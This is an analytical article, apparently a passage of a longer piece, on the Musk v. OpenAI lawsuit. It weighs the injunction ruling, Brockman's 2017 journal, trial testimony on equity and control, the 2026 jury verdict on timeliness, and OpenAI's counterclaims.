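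She found that these emails conveyed altruistic motives and included reassurances from Altman and Brockman when they thought Musk was upset. She therefore rejected OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" it had sought donations on those terms. But there was no contract or gift document, and the emails, "though highly suggestive", did not by themselves show that Musk was likely to win.

The judge weighed the emails against evidence suggesting that Musk had himself considered converting OpenAI into a for-profit company. This is the post's main argument, but she gave it one sentence, citing an exhibit to Musk's own complaint, and never mentioned the post. She used the evidence as an example of why the emails were not enough, and did not find that it defeated his claim.

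The judge may even have been generous to Musk. The emails she listed in his favour include his August 2017 reply, "This is very annoying". Zilis had just passed on the others' demand for limits on his control, so he could have been annoyed about that rather than about profit. The judge also described his September email as showing annoyance at moves "towards a profit motive", although he was replying to a letter about his own control.

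The judge called Musk's chance of success "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. The other parts of the legal test didn't help him because they depended on the same question. *If* a trust existed, she wrote, preventing a breach would serve the public interest and the balance of hardships "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". She noted that Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that there is "significant and irreparable harm" when the public's money funds a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. Local News Matters called that passage a "curveball", given the rest of the ruling. The passage is easier to reconcile with her remark at the hearing if the harm is to taxpayers, who subsidise charitable donations, and not to Musk. In a footnote she added that his $97.4 billion offer "does undermine the claim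 of irreparable harm".

That combination explains the early trial. She could not tell from the emails whether there was a trust, but if there was one, a conversion might do serious public harm before anyone found out. The whole case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028. So she offered to try the trust claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, in the autumn of 2025, if the parties put everything else on hold. Toberoff said that Musk intended to accept, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). (The trial took place in 2026.)

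### The dispute over what the order meant

OpenAI's account of the ruling is accurate but incomplete. It wrote that Musk had not "demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits" of his claims, but the judge's sentence continues, "sufficient to obtain an injunction". OpenAI left out those words, as well as the "toss-up", the early trial and her rejection of its "no evidence" argument. It was right that she had thrown out several claims. She dismissed two counts entirely and ruled that Musk could not personally bring a third, though xAI still could.

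Lovely erred in the opposite direction. He thought the open question was whether Musk had standing, the right to sue, and that the judge had "essentially" written that the injunction would be justified if Musk clearly had it. A former OpenAI employee told him that Musk's chance of winning in that case would be "definitely over 75%". Astral Codex Ten repeated this reading and noted that the largest market on the subject on the prediction site Manifold had dropped sharply after the ruling, while a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus had not.

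In an online discussion titled *A judge has ruled that on the merits Musk is probably correct*, a reader who said they were not a lawyer objected that whether a trust existed was a question of fact that went to the merits of the claim. The order supports the reader. In footnote 11, the judge found Musk's standing "sufficient" for purposes of the motion and refused to dismiss the claim on that ground. If standing had been the only obstacle, her remarks about harm and hardship would mean that Musk had a strong case. But the obstacle was whether a trust existed, so she was describing what would follow if he proved that it did, which he had not yet done.

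Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor at Delaware Law School, doubted that Musk could stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit. She told Meyer that without a binding contract, a donor can't prevent a nonprofit from converting, just as a parent can't choose a grown child's career. She thought the case would depend on whether Altman's written reply to Musk's threat to stop funding created a valid claim or was only "an illusory promise".

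Lovely's practical point is stronger than his legal one. Dorff called the ruling "a big win for Musk" because a pending trial would make it hard for OpenAI to move quickly, and investors could ask for their $6.6 billion back if the company had not restructured by October 2026.

Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, gave the reading closest to the ruling's text. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), he took the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence before ordering such an extreme remedy.

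## What private notes and sworn testimony added

The judge had little evidence besides emails when she called Musk's chances a toss-up in March 2025. Discovery later produced a private journal Greg Brockman kept in 2017, and Musk's lawyers quoted it in a court filing in January 2026. On 16 January OpenAI responded with *The truth Elon left out*, a web page that showed the lawyers' quotations beside longer extracts from the same notes.

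### Brockman's journal

The disputed entry is from 6 November 2017, nearly seven weeks after Musk ended the talks. OpenAI's 2024 post skips this period. Musk's lawyers argued that his co-founders "secretly had other plans" at the time, and they relied on four passages:

- After a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that their "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", the founders' name for a public benefit corporation.
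- He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".
- He expected Musk to say, "correctly", that "we weren't honest with him in the end", since they still hoped to set up a for-profit.
- He thought "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt".

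According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October what Musk wanted from them if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit: two more board seats for him, a promise not to quit for some time, and a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff elsewhere. OpenAI's explanation of the journal is that Brockman was deciding whether they could honestly accept these terms. OpenAI says they never accepted, so "[n]o one ever lied to Elon".

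The second passage fits that explanation well. Brockman was worried about telling a lie, which makes a settled plan to tell one unlikely. But the statement he then drafted for Musk was evasive. It said that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went, but a few lines later he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". 3DTested's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* quotes a blunter line from the court files: "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon."

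Musk's lawyers ended the third quotation before the words "just without him". Those words help both sides, because they show that Musk had been part of the for-profit plan and that Brockman and Sutskever had something to hide from him. The line about stealing is similarly ambiguous. Brockman was objecting to a conversion that excluded Musk, and he did not say that one would be wrong if Musk took part.

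OpenAI also says the pair's preference for a for-profit "was not a secret" and that they shared their thinking with Musk and his staff. It describes conversations with Zilis but prints no message telling Musk about this preference, and Brockman's own worry about honesty suggests Musk did not fully know what they were thinking.

The longer extracts make the plan look much less settled than the lawyers' version does. Sutskever said he had "some pref for b-corp" but could "be made happy in the non-profit world". Altman wanted Musk to stay. Brockman ranked the options as a B-corp with suitable controls, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to start something else. Later in the entry he recorded a meeting at which Musk doubted they could raise the money but was "super supportive of us trying".

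Brockman testified at trial that OpenAI's mission was his first priority, but he had also written in his journal about how he might make a billion dollars, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. By its count, he has since made about $30 billion.

### The September call notes

The same web page includes notes of a September 2017 call among Musk, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk's lawyers had cited them as evidence that he insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes, however, Musk wanted to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and which would be a "B-corp or C-corp or something". He added that they must not lose the moral high ground.

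Sutskever raised the idea of keeping the nonprofit and adding an ordinary corporation, but he preferred a new company that would be "beholden to the mission". Musk agreed. He said he would not shut down the nonprofit, which "should still exist in some form", and promised to start the B-corp process the next day.

These are notes rather than a recording, but they are better evidence for the post's main claim than anything OpenAI published in 2024. Musk had already expressed doubts in December 2016, months before the founders began negotiating, when he wrote to associates at Neuralink that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

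OpenAI goes too far when it says that Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". Its restructuring, completed in October 2025, put a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit. OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion in January 2026. Local News Matters reported that the nonprofit's and the corporation's boards were identical except for one person.

The call notes contain no statement that the nonprofit would control the new company or own any of it. Musk had asked for something "essentially philanthropic" before Sutskever spoke, but OpenAI credits Sutskever, "not Elon", with the idea of tying the for-profit to the mission.

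### Testimony on equity and control

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. By then, Fortune (2026) reported, Musk had two claims left against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). Microsoft faced a claim of aiding and abetting the alleged breach of trust.

Musk did not deny that he had wanted a majority of the shares. According to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*, he testified, "I needed to make sure it would go in the right direction," and pointed out that he was providing most of the capital. He told jurors that his majority was meant to dilute quickly as new investors came in, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

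Altman agreed that Musk had described his control as temporary, but testified that Musk would not sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). The documents support Altman's account, because the others had asked for an "ironclad agreement" on ending Musk's control, and Musk's board plan had no end date.

The evidence on equity is less tidy than the post's phrase "demanded majority equity". One trial exhibit is an email to Musk from Jared Birchall, his wealth manager, with an ownership table attached:

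| Holder | Proposed share |
|---|---|
| Musk | 51.20% |
| Altman | 11.01% |
| Brockman | 11.01% |
| Sutskever | 11.01% |
| Remainder, including employees | 15.77% |

The Verge gives the founders' percentages, and the last row is the remainder. Birchall described the table as a clearer version of the one "that Ilya and Greg are proposing". So Sutskever and Brockman, who later objected to Musk's power, had themselves proposed giving him more than half the company. They may have been yielding to his demands. Brockman had been fairly set on an equal split in August, and Zilis reported in early September that Musk would hardly negotiate on a stake of 50 to 60 percent. In another September exchange about a table from Brockman and Sutskever, Musk replied, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here."

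Altman described the split as Musk's proposal and said he had wanted "to stand up for Greg and Ilya" because it undervalued their work. Musk and Altman therefore agree that a Musk majority was under discussion. It is less certain who first suggested it, though the Zilis message points to Musk.

The post claims that Musk demanded to be CEO. Musk testified that he remembered discussing serving as co-chair with Altman. When asked who was to be CEO, he said, "I don't recall." Sutskever and Brockman's September 2017 letter is better evidence than Musk's memory nearly nine years later.

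Two of the more striking stories still come only from OpenAI's side. One is about the $80 billion for a city on Mars, which OpenAI repeated in January 2026, again without notes of the conversation. The other, which was not in the 2024 post, comes from Altman's testimony. He said that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk answered that "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman called this "particularly hair-raising". OpenAI had told a similar story in January, so Altman did not invent it on the stand, but OpenAI's account is not independent support.

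### Who set up the registered company

The trial exhibits added evidence, missing from the post, that Musk ordered the registration of Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. In August 2017, Zilis and Birchall discussed filing for a for-profit branch. "Elon wants to have control to prevent this from going squirrely," she told him. In September, Musk texted Zilis and others, "We should get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp".

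OpenAI's claim that Musk "actually created" the company is fair, given these messages and his promise on the September call. But in the same text Musk said he had promised the B-corp to "Greg and Ilya". He was carrying out a plan the three of them had discussed, and Sutskever had proposed on the call that the new company be called OpenAI. The post mentions the registration among Musk's demands, which makes it look more like something he did alone.

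### Why the talks failed

Musk and his co-founders gave the jury incompatible explanations. Musk said the others "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and really wanted a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible. He believed Altman had supported his proposal at first and then "convinced Greg and Ilya to go against" it.

Brockman testified that no one person should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI", according to AIChief. Altman said Musk's insistence on complete control had made him "extremely uncomfortable".

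Musk has a point about the reversal, since Sutskever and Brockman admitted in their September letter that they had been close to committing. His explanation for it is weaker. In that letter they offered to give up their equity, which is unusual for people trying to get as many shares as possible. They also questioned Altman's motives, which would be odd if he had persuaded them to reverse course. Two days later Zilis told Musk that Altman had "lost a lot of trust" in the pair, had found them "childish at times", and was taking ten days away to consider whether he wanted to keep working with them. She was reporting what Altman told her, but the message fits a three-way quarrel better than a plot led by Altman.

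Zilis and Sutskever also testified. Bloomberg Government's coverage of Sutskever dealt with his part in removing Altman in 2023, so his words from 2017 remain the best guide to what he thought that year. Zilis's messages are valuable because she worked for Musk and had no reason to favour his co-founders. Her messages support OpenAI's account of what Musk wanted and Musk's account of what the others told him afterwards about continuing as a nonprofit.

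The journal is also better evidence for OpenAI's account of Tesla than the email in the post. By 6 November the co-founders were debating whether to depend on Tesla, and Brockman concluded that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla". Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a merger, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI is the only source for some other parts of the story. It says Musk called the failure of the for-profit a happy accident because the for-profit could never have raised enough money. It also says he backed raising $10 billion in January 2018 through an initial coin offering, a sale of new cryptocurrency. By the end of that month he had written that he "will not support it".

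Musk's donations complicate his account. He testified that he gave OpenAI a total of $38 million. In August 2017, before his written threat to stop funding, he told Birchall to keep holding back his usual quarterly $5 million. That month Birchall put his gifts at $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017. If those figures are complete, Musk gave less than $7 million later, well short of the roughly $10.3 million his lawyers claimed in their 2024 motion, though the two counts may treat rent differently. Musk said his support in later years was mainly the rent on OpenAI's building. The size of the later donations matters because his argument about a promise was strongest for that money.

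### The verdict of 18 May 2026

A nine-person jury found unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she adopted it at once and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it. The claim against Microsoft failed too. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the timing questions on the verdict form.

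Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and filed his federal suit in August 2024, so the dispute was about what had happened, and what he knew, before August 2021. OpenAI argued that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit in 2019. According to Daily Journal, Musk replied that the breach was not complete until a 2023 investment removed the caps on profits, or at least that he did not know of it until then. The judge had twice refused to decide the point herself because it depended on disputed facts.

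The 2017 negotiations could not have started the limitations period by themselves, because discussing a for-profit is not a breach of trust, and Musk took part in the discussions. But they made it harder for him to say that later events had surprised him, because he had bargained over shares and board seats in a for-profit OpenAI and could be expected to recognise one.

Musk also had plenty of notice of OpenAI's for-profit plans after he left in February 2018. When he left, Zilis asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing", and he said yes. On 31 August 2018, Altman sent him the terms for investing in the planned for-profit. Zilis forwarded them to Birchall, who called it a "[p]retty plain vanilla for-profit structure". In September 2020, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

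Musk testified that he knew about the early for-profit discussions but that Altman told him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits*. He said Altman had also reassured him about the 2020 post. Local News Matters reported that he said the 2019 and 2021 investments had not troubled him because the investors' returns were capped. His position is coherent and matches his view that a charity may own a business but may not become one, but the jury evidently did not think it made his suit timely. The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can say how much weight they gave the 2017 evidence compared with the term sheet or the Twitter post.

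The jurors also did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had made a binding promise to Musk, or broken it. They did not need to judge the post either. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, repeated its central claim in her closing argument, telling jurors that Musk had wanted "a for-profit company that he could control", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jurors could have found that he sued too late whether or not they believed that claim.

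Both sides overstated the verdict. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said it confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", Daily Journal reported, but the jury made no finding about Musk's motives. Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had ruled only on "a calendar technicality" and never on the merits. He was right that they had not ruled on the merits, but he also wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", which the judge and jury had not decided.

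### The appeal and OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that an appeal could be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, according to Taha (2026), in *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*. Appeals courts are slower to overturn findings of fact than rulings on law. An appeal also faced a procedural obstacle because the trial had covered only a few of Musk's claims and the rest were still pending. Steven Molo, his lead trial lawyer, expected to ask the judge to let an appeal go ahead without waiting for them. There seem to be no public reports of progress since then.

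OpenAI's counterclaims were also unresolved at the time of the verdict. OpenAI filed them in April 2025, repeating much of the post's story as formal allegations. It said more plainly than in the post that all three co-founders "agreed with Musk that it was time to create a for-profit entity". It asked the court to hold Musk responsible for a campaign of harassment and to stop him from continuing it. The judge refused to dismiss the counterclaims in August 2025 (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

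The most specific allegation is that Musk's $97.4 billion offer of February 2025 was a sham. OpenAI says the offer letter included no evidence of financing. It also says that one backer, Ron Baron, admitted on television to committing only $5 million and suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. A trial exhibit is evidence against this allegation. A week before the offer, Musk texted Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to ask whether he was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others", according to an index of the exhibits on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and AI models. Musk may well have wanted to disrupt the restructuring, but he also approached someone who could have helped pay for the purchase.
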